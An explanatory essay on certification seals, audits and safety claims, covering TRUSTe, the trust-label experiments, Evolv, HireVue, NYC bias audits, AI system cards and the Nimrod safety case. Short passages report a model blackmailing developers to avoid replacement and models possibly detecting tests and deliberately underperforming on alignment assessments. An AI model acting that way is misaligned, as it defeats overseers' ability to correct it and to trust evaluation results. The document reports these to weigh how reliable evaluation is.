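Companies also decide whether to apply for a certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. He compared the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

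| | Sites rated untrustworthy | All sites in the group | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman still found this link when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. Sites with BBBOnLine's seal did slightly better than average, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

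A seal should make visitors more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites (about 38 in every 10,000) than on trustworthy ones (about 17). Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a lax check attracts the applicants that most need to look good. A famous shop that customers already trust gains little from a seal, while an unknown site that plans to sell customers' email addresses may gain a lot. A strict certifier would reject that site. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, collected fees only from the sites it certified, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it was slow and had issued only 631 certificates.

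Edelman suggests that some visitors never learn to distrust a seal like this and others learn slowly, so later applicants benefit from the good reputation of earlier ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

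TRUSTe rejected an earlier version of the study. TRUSTe (2006) said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may have helped, but the figures don't show how many bad applicants got through. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't test for what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practices in general. Even so, about 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, so treating the seal as proof of a scam would have been a mistake.

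### How far the findings apply to AI evaluation

AI developers usually choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, and often pay them. Gujarat's regulator had numerical limits on pollution and standard ways to measure it, so a second team could show that a reading was false. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how much help with a chemical weapon is too much. Repeat checks should be easier for AI, though, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested and let another team repeat the test, while a factory's wastewater changes from day to day.

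Some AI evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, are under less financial pressure than Gujarat's auditors were, though they still depend on developers for access. Reputation probably also matters more in AI because the field is so small. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to have better incentives in markets with few firms, but warn that recent American experience suggests small markets aren't enough without regulatory oversight. The three big credit rating agencies were famous and still gave top grades to investments that collapsed. A mistake also hurts an evaluator's reputation only if somebody notices it, and people may never connect a delayed harm to the test that missed the flaw.

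Developers sometimes disclose results that a seller shopping for ratings would hide. OpenAI, for example, told METR about other incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. A published pass therefore doesn't imply hidden failures. But a developer could admit to some misbehaviour and still conceal a more serious problem. The evaluator's right to publish is better evidence that a good verdict wasn't selectively released. Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team, so a good verdict from that team is unlikely to be one that Anthropic picked from several.

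Edelman's findings probably apply more to small AI vendors than to the leading developers. Evaluators want to test the most advanced models whether or not the developer needs a better reputation. A little-known company that sells a hiring tool can choose whether to seek a certificate and which certifier to pay, much like the websites Edelman studied.

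## Whether labels and seals change people's trust

A company that sells a hiring tool has a commercial reason to pay for a certificate only if seeing it makes people more willing to accept the tool. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues tested this with an imaginary hiring tool called MyJob. They asked 128 people to imagine applying to a company that used MyJob to decide who got an interview. Half also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and a short explanation of it. On scales from 1 to 7, the people who saw the label rated MyJob's competence about 0.95 points higher than the others, and their intention to use such a system 1.10 points higher.

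They also agreed more with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", by 0.84 points on average. An expert panel's approval is a poor reason to think that software cares about anyone, so the label seems to have improved their impression of the product in general, including qualities the panel could hardly have checked.

### How much trust a label adds

The same team found the effect again in two larger studies, though its size varied a lot. In the second study, 232 people saw MyJob with no label, the simple label, or a more detailed one listing seven principles from a European Commission expert group. In the third, 846 people rated either high-stakes systems (for hiring and university admissions) or low-stakes ones (for recommending music and TV series). Nearly all of them lived in the UK, and they were recruited to match its population by age, gender and ethnicity.

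An earlier Swiss survey found a smaller effect. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) let each of 302 people choose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. Participants rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and then rated the same two systems again, this time understanding that both had the label.

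The table shows each change as a percentage of the scale's range, so a rise of 0.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 10%. The figures from de Almeida and colleagues measure trust in the system's competence.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Rise in trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Same people before and after | 6.6 points out of 100 | 7% |
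| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Same people before and after | 9.1 points out of 100 | 9% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first study | 128 | Simple label or none | 0.95 on a 1–7 scale | 16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | 232 | Simple label or none | 2.06 on a 1–7 scale | 34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | 232 | Detailed label or none | 2.63 on a 1–7 scale | 44% |
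| De Almeida and colleagues, third study | 846 | Detailed label or none | 0.79 on a 1–7 scale | 13% |

The third study by de Almeida and colleagues is probably the best guide, because it had the largest and most representative sample. For the first two, the researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages. Most participants lived in Germany, and their average age was about 28. These sampling limits don't explain why the simple label had twice the effect in the second study as in the first, since the product and recruitment method were the same. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36, don't overlap. The label raised trust in all three studies, but the typical size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

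Even in the third study, the average intention to use the system with the label was only about neutral, at 4.04 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Without the label, people were slightly unwilling to use it, averaging 3.40.

The Swiss survey had no control group, and its participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. Between the two ratings, they answered questions about the label, including whether it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Someone who had just said yes would have felt some pressure to rate higher the second time. Simply being asked twice probably didn't matter much, because in the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, people who rated two unlabelled systems in a row gave them similar scores. The foundation that issues the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, though the researchers say they ran the study and wrote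 it up independently.

The two teams got different results on whether labels raise trust more when the stakes are high. In the Swiss survey, the rise was larger for high-stakes systems, but people also trusted those systems less to begin with (49 points, compared with 67), so trust had more room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high or low stakes and found almost no difference in the label's effect. They suggest that people may assume the certifiers have already taken the higher risk into account. If so, the same seal could reassure people about a medical system as much as about a playlist, even though the medical system needs a far more demanding check.

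### What the label covered

The label in the Swiss survey is a real one, the Digital Trust Label, which the nonprofit foundation Swiss Digital Initiative awards to digital services. Before it does so, outside auditors examine the service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction, and a separate committee reviews their report. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that period.

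The foundation designed the label for digital services in general. Under "reliability", for example, the provider must safeguard the continuity of the service. About half of the participants chose medical diagnosis as their high-stakes case. A patient could easily take a "reliable" diagnostic system to be one that usually gets the diagnosis right, but a system could stay online all year and still misread scans.

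Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, long enough to compare the label's headings with their definitions. Eleven indicated that the definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, and eight said this of "reliability", but only two said it of "fair user interaction". Some noticed that the label omitted how often a system gave correct answers, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 81% of people preferred an AI system with the label, though only 55% thought that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

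In the second study by de Almeida and colleagues, the detailed label raised ratings of MyJob's competence by another 0.55 points over the simple one. The detailed label added a list of principles, but did not include how the panel had checked them, how well MyJob had done on each, or which version the panel had examined. The researchers conclude that comprehensive information on a label helps to build trust, but a certifier could get the same improvement by printing its existing criteria on the label, without doing more testing.

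Participants may have been right to trust the labelled product more. In the third study, they read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after an expert panel verified that the product met certain criteria. Anyone who believed this had a reason to think better of the product.

A clearer test of wording keeps the facts the same and changes only the words, as Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015) did in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*. The agency can call an experimental drug for a serious condition a "breakthrough therapy" based on preliminary results. The researchers gave nearly 600 people short descriptions of a drug. People whose description added the word "breakthrough" or "promising" thought the drug was more effective and the evidence for it stronger than people who read the same facts without either word. "Breakthrough"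 does carry some information, because the agency has seen early results that impressed it, but the descriptions that used it gave no additional evidence.

"Independently tested" could have a similar effect if a developer added it to a description that already gave the results. Its effect is less clear in an ordinary announcement, where the phrase often replaces the results.

### Why some seals have no effect

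Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust seals generally didn't affect participants' trust in AI systems, but trust did increase among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Trust in the issuer may largely explain the disagreement with the other experiments. De Almeida and colleagues introduced their label by mentioning a specialist foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group. Scharowski and colleagues used the label of a nonprofit foundation. Participants had little reason to doubt either issuer. People have much less reason to rely on a seal from an organisation they don't know or don't trust.

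When Scharowski and colleagues asked the Swiss participants an open question about who should issue a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees also said that auditors should have no financial ties to the organisations they audit. These preferences are sensible, but people can rarely tell from a seal on a product page whether its issuer meets them.

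Trust in an issuer and trust in the product could also be linked because people who trust institutions in general may trust technology in general. They would rate both the issuer and the product highly even if they ignored the seal. To rule this out, researchers would have to show everybody the same seal and randomly vary the issuer's name.

Experience with labels on other products has also made people wary. One of the Swiss interviewees complained that there were now 20 labels for organic food and that consumers could hardly tell them apart. Another said of the Digital Trust Label's criteria, "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Scharowski and colleagues mention the CE mark, by which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU requirements. Some manufacturers have used it on products that don't meet them. Certifiers responded with additional quality labels, which confused consumers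 further.

This scepticism protects people from worthless seals, but it may also lead customers to ignore the seal of a strict certifier that enters a market full of lax ones.

### How people judge products without a label

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label that rated a product's trustworthiness as low (red), intermediate (yellow) or high (green). She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Four products had no label, four had a red label, four had a yellow one and four had a green one. Participants learned that the colours showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

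Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the circle's colour went from red to yellow to green, and people were willing to pay more for a product with a better colour. The statistical evidence that these effects exist was overwhelming, but it doesn't show that they were large. Half of the products also came with an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through," but the slogans made no difference. People apparently gave more weight to the coloured circle than to the seller's own praise.

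Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, without assessing the products, and didn't tell participants what a product had to do to earn a green light. She did this to separate the effect of the label from the qualities of the product. But because a fridge with a green label was no more trustworthy than one with a red label, her experiment can't show that labels help people to trust the right products, although she suggests that they do.

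People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the colours, giving higher ratings to products labelled green and lower ratings to those labelled red. Pfeuffer is cautious about this result because some participants' ratings may already have been near the bottom of the scale, with little room to fall. Still, it doesn't support the idea that knowing more about AI makes people rely less on labels. Even an expert can't learn from the label alone how its issuer tested the product.

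Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues that it puts people at risk of trusting poor products too much and good ones too little. But a middling guess was reasonable in her experiment, because participants saw equal numbers of red, yellow and green products. If they assumed that an unlabelled product came from the same mix, they would expect it to be average.

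Outside the laboratory, treating unlabelled products as average could be a serious mistake. Where labels are voluntary, a company that expects a red light won't apply for one. The unlabelled products will then include many that would have failed, along with good products whose makers couldn't afford the assessment or hadn't yet applied. If customers still treat all of them as average, a company with a poor product does better without a label than with an accurate one. In Lizzeri's model of certifiers, buyers assume the worst about a seller that has no certificate. Real customers may be too forgiving to push companies into applying, which is a good argument for Pfeuffer's proposal to make such labels compulsory.

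People seem to trust an unlabelled system slightly less after seeing a labelled one. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues showed every participant two systems, one after the other. For half of the participants, one of the two had a label. These people rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Their ratings of its goodwill and integrity were lower too, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

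So a label can reduce trust in a competitor's product, in this case by over a third of the amount it raised trust in the labelled one. This is fair if the competitor avoided the check because its product would have failed, but not if the product is sound and the certifier has a long waiting list. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the researchers told participants outright that the second system had not received a certification label, and few companies would say that on their own product page.

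### Whether experience corrects a false impression

A label's influence could wear off once people find out how well the product works. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant. These effects faded with use, as participants began judging the system by its reliability. A vendor's summary is weaker evidence than the paper, but the result is plausible, since people who have watched a system make mistakes can judge it without relying on a certificate.

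Experience can correct misplaced trust only if people notice the system's mistakes. Suppose a certified system gets one answer in ten wrong, and someone uses it 20 times. If she checks every answer, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If the certificate reassures her so much that she checks only one answer in four, the chance falls to about 40%. A label that makes people check less can therefore delay their discovery that it was misleading.

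Experience hardly helps with rare harms. The model in the earlier example does something seriously harmful in one conversation in ten million. Someone who has 20 conversations a day with it for a year, or 7,300 in total, has about a one in 1,400 chance of seeing the harm. Among a million such people, around 730 would see it.

If a user sees no failure in 7,300 conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 2,400. That limit is roughly 4,000 times the model's true rate, so she can't tell from experience whether she is using this model or one that is thousands of times more dangerous. If a seal persuaded her to trust the model, a pleasant year with it will probably strengthen that trust, even if the check behind the seal was worthless.

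Misplaced distrust can be as hard to correct as misplaced trust. Someone who avoids a sound model because it has no label, or because she distrusts all labels, doesn't get the experience with it that might change her mind.

### Trust that follows the quality of the evidence

Greater trust is an improvement only if the product deserves it, but De Almeida and colleagues, like Scharowski and colleagues, treat a rise in trust as a sign that a label works. Participants in these experiments could not tell whether the products deserved more trust, because almost all of them were imaginary or only briefly described, and the researchers varied the label without varying the quality of any check. Websites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy. If the seal raised visitors' trust as much as the labels in these experiments did, it made their judgement worse.

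Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, came closer to testing whether people respond to the evidence behind a sign of quality. In a randomised experiment with a large American sample, they showed people answers from an AI search engine. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more, even when the links were wrong or the AI had invented them. Marking how certain the AI was about its answers lowered trust, whether the certainty was high or low.

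References differ from certificates in that readers can check them by clicking a link. This makes the result more worrying for safety claims. If people trust an answer because it has references they could check but mostly don't, they are unlikely to be more demanding about a safety test, which most of them can't inspect. The finding about certainty is also discouraging for evaluators who report their doubts honestly, though readers may react differently to a safety report than to a search result.

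Most of this research also relies on what people say. Participants in the MyJob experiments didn't apply for jobs, and Pfeuffer's participants didn't buy fridges. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people behave in real life much as they do in imagined scenarios. That may be true of small decisions, but a hospital buying a diagnostic system has lawyers, a budget and months to decide. A seal may matter less to such a buyer, or it may matter more if a manager needs a way to justify the choice to colleagues.

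The products in these experiments also differ greatly from the most advanced AI models. People rated hiring tools, playlists and fridges, and they could react quite differently to a claim that a model won't help someone make a chemical weapon. Some readers would first learn of this danger from the announcement that testers had looked for it, and they might end up more worried than before.

Researchers could easily test directly how details about testing affect people's trust in a safety claim. They could show everyone the sentence "The model was independently tested for safety" and randomly add a description of the four-day engagement, a description of the six-month one, or nothing. They would then ask how likely the model was to have a serious flaw. If people gave similar answers after reading about either engagement, fuller disclosure wouldn't help them much on its own. If they thought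 a serious flaw was clearly less likely after reading the six-month description, the usual announcement would be leaving out information they can understand and use.

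## Cases in which the label claimed more than the check

The hiring tool in the label experiments was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by trusting it. Schools, employers and the Royal Air Force have relied on real safety claims, and in several cases someone later compared the wording of the claim with the testing behind it.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons. In a press release on 20 February 2024, it listed the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the testers who had found its scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. The NPSA is part of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. A head teacher choosing a scanner could reasonably infer that British security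 officials had tested and approved this one.

The BBC found that the NPSA doesn't do this type of testing. Evolv replied that it had spoken to the NPSA and changed the press release "to better reflect the process taken". It said Metrix NDT, an independent British company, had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA standards. Metrix agreed that it had run tests, but told the BBC it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit. The scanner may still have done well in those tests.

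Thruvision, another maker of walk-through scanners, described a similar test more carefully in October 2025. *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025) reports that the NPSA confirmed that Thruvision had followed the right test method and that its published results accurately reflected the scanner's performance. The NPSA also made clear that the method doesn't produce a pass or a fail. But anyone who read only the headline would have seen "tested by NPSA", which is close to the claim Evolv had to change.

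In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed its scanner would detect all weapons. The complaint described a seven-inch knife that the scanner reportedly missed at a school in October 2022, and that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. Silicon UK also mentions tests in which the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but even a 25% miss rate would fall far short of Evolv's alleged claim.

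Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanner's performance and about "testing, or the results of any testing". The allegations the FTC publicised don't include the claim about British testing.

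The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to see for themselves how well the scanner worked. But in a month, a school mostly learns how often the scanner stops people for carrying laptops. It learns little about how often the scanner misses knives, because very few people bring one.

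When BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* raised similar doubts about knives, Evolv said it had told venues about all of the scanner's "capabilities and limitations". Even if it had, a parent or concert-goer would not have been told. A venue that worried mainly about guns could still have good reason to buy the scanner, if it had seen test results for guns.

### HireVue's audit

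HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In a January press release, HireVue (2021) said an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that the auditors had examined an assessment for early-career candidates as "a representative use case".

The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted it accurately. But ORCAA also wrote in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The audit didn't cover the custom assessments HireVue builds for individual clients.

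ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and how that would affect them, ranked their concerns, and agreed with HireVue on a list of tasks. It took HireVue's word on which tasks were complete. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA didn't look at the software's code or training data, though HireVue said it had not restricted the auditors' access.

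ORCAA found that the software gave candidates the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given them. This doesn't establish that candidates with high scores go on to do the job well.

An employer who read the press release could reasonably conclude that auditors had examined HireVue's algorithms and found them fair. Press coverage reinforced this impression. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that the audit "mostly gave HireVue good marks", and SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* repeated the phrase "work as advertised" to human resources managers, the likely buyers of the software. The same press release also announced that HireVue had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. HireVue said this change and the audit were independent, but a hurried reader might have credited the audit with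 a change that began before it.

People discovered the gap because they could read ORCAA's report, although they first had to sign a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get good press. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed this. The company told The Markup that it had published the report and had specified in the press release that the audit covered one scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

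HireVue's defence is fairly good on scope, since the press release did mention early-career hiring. It is weaker on the word "representative", which its auditor, ORCAA, had declined to endorse. ORCAA is also partly responsible. It listed "work as advertised" first among its main findings, but put the caveats about scope on an earlier page and the caveat about unverified fixes near the end.

The audit also did some good. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough short answers for accurate scoring, then let the software score them, which eliminated the difference.

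### New York City's bias audits

HireVue volunteered for its audit, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers to get what it calls a "bias audit" if they use automated tools to make hiring decisions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists requirements to commission an independent audit every year, post it publicly, and tell candidates that the employer uses such a tool, but no requirement to reach a particular score.

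The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, so the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a practice may be disadvantaging a group.

Suppose an employer replaced its hiring tool with a coin flip. From 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would pick about 500 of each, so the ratio of their selection rates would be close to 1. The audit result would look excellent, even though the coin flip would pick incompetent applicants as readily as competent ones. A low ratio can also mislead. If more applicants in one group hold a licence that the job requires, a sound tool will select that group more often.

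HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI Consulting to carry out one of these audits, which it described as covering race, gender and combinations of the two. The result would not show whether the software marks down older applicants. HireVue's headline was that it "leads industry in fair and ethical hiring practice", although it was announcing only that it had hired an auditor.

A job applicant could reasonably take "bias audit" to mean that somebody had checked whether the tool would treat her fairly, and an employer might assume that an audited tool picks good staff. The law's requirements are public, but both would have to read past the name to learn them. Voluntary audits can have the same limit. *Who audits the auditors?* describes an audit of software by another company, Pymetrics. The auditors did examine the code and found it largely free of social bias, but they didn't address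 whether it identified the best applicants.

Many employers may not be doing even this much. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and found that some of the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. One company could account for several of the 17 instances.

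The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants have the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether an employer with no bias audit on its website is ignoring the law or doesn't use AI to screen people. DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, says that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still citing the Comptroller's findings as evidence of "significant enforcement gaps".

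### System cards and dangerous capabilities

AI developers usually publish more about their tests than HireVue's press release did, but readers can still struggle to see how the developers reached their conclusions. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests for dangerous capabilities. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that a model was safe.

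One of his examples was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that, according to several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats, a level it classes as high risk. A non-specialist could reasonably infer that the tests showed o3 was just below that threshold.

*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* reviews the four tests that OpenAI reported. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", which means it could soon stop distinguishing a good model from a better one. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly didn't rule one out. OpenAI hadn't explained how it reached its conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have changed that conclusion.

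OpenAI may still have been right. The tests covered knowledge and troubleshooting, and a novice with expert advice could lack the practical skill to grow a pathogen. If this was OpenAI's reasoning, the company needed to state it so that readers could weigh it. The phrase "on the cusp" is a warning, though, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have chosen other words.

Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic hadn't tried hard enough to elicit the model's full ability, and that this had lowered its scores on at least one of the tests and probably on more.

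Stein-Perlman could make these criticisms because the companies had published their scores. He mainly wanted companies to report their results and explain how they interpreted them. He accepted that better testing and firm accountability would cost more.

One reader complained in a reply that, after all the publicity about Claude blackmailing developers who tried to replace it, he had expected a detailed account but found only several lines in Anthropic's system card. Frightening claims can also spread much further than the details people need to judge them.

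*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

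More recent system cards and risk reports also rely on alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model has harmful aims or behaves deceptively. A developer who cites one is claiming that it would have caught a serious problem. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that these assessments are less reliable than developers suggest. Models can probably tell when they are being tested, and they might deliberately underperform. Some of the wording is cautious, and at least one claim that Redwood discusses comes from a source that is only "moderately confident" in it. Redwood says METR broadly agrees with the developers that the assessments are reliable, but with more uncertainty. A reader who sees only a risk report's conclusion would miss that difference.

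### The Nimrod safety case

Asking for a safety case is one way to make developers spell out their reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training in September 2026. Other industries have used them for much longer, and the British military's experience with the Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft shows how badly they can go wrong.

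From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for British military aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces an official summary of how the Nimrod's was produced. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as "independent advisor". The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. An airman who knew this could reasonably have believed that experts had looked for anything likely to bring the aircraft down, and that an outsider had checked their work.

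On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports his explanation that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this had little reason to look hard for a fire risk, and they could finish the paperwork without finding one.

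The ministry, BAE's customer, was in a poor position to judge the work. The Independent quotes the review's finding that BAE "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard" and made only vague recommendations for "further work". Haddon-Cave also held the ministry substantially responsible and partly blamed QinetiQ. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

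Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that a skilful and careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). He had a point about the name, because people who set out to write a "safety case" know from the start what they are supposed to conclude.

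### Different kinds of failure

Evolv's claim about the NPSA was false, and the BBC could expose it by asking the agency. The narrow scope of New York's bias audits is harder to object to. Even if the auditor calculates the figures correctly and the employer reports them accurately, applicants may still believe the audit covered more than it did.

HireVue's announcement and the system cards mainly lacked qualifications. HireVue's readers needed the auditor's caveats, and o3's readers needed the reasoning that connected its scores to OpenAI's conclusion. HireVue also called the audited case "representative", which was closer to false than the rest of its announcement. The Nimrod safety case was a formal document that nobody seriously tested. Readers could have studied every caveat in it without learning about the fire risk, because the safety case overlooked the danger or played it down.

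These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are. An equally long list of accurate labels would be just as unrepresentative. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to pick safety claims at random and compare each one with its check. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies comes closest, but it measured whether employers followed a law rather than whether they described their audits accurately. The list also leaves out undetected failures. Journalists could question Evolv's testers and critics could read ORCAA's report, but a developer that keeps both its evaluator and the results secret is much less likely to be caught.

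## What a non-specialist can check without technical knowledge

The BBC checked Evolv's claim about British testing of its weapons scanner by asking the agency that Evolv had named, and learned that the claim was wrong. It didn't have to test the scanner itself. Anyone can check many facts about a safety claim in the same way, such as how long the testers worked and who paid them. Deciding whether to believe the testers is harder, especially when another expert disagrees with them.

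### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they present, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge an expert's technical argument but may be able to judge how a debate went. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent never answers hers, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. In the dispute over OpenAI's o3, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the company hadn't explained which test scores would have changed its conclusion. A specific reply would have counted in OpenAI's favour even with readers who couldn't follow the biology. But most safety claims appear in announcements that nobody debates, and a developer may ignore a critic just because the critic is little known.

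Agreement from a second expert helps only if her opinion is at least partly independent of the first. Let H be the claim that a model is sound, and suppose that experts X and Y both endorse it. Once the novice has taken X's opinion into account, Y's endorsement should multiply his odds on H by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false)

If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y repeats X only 40% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

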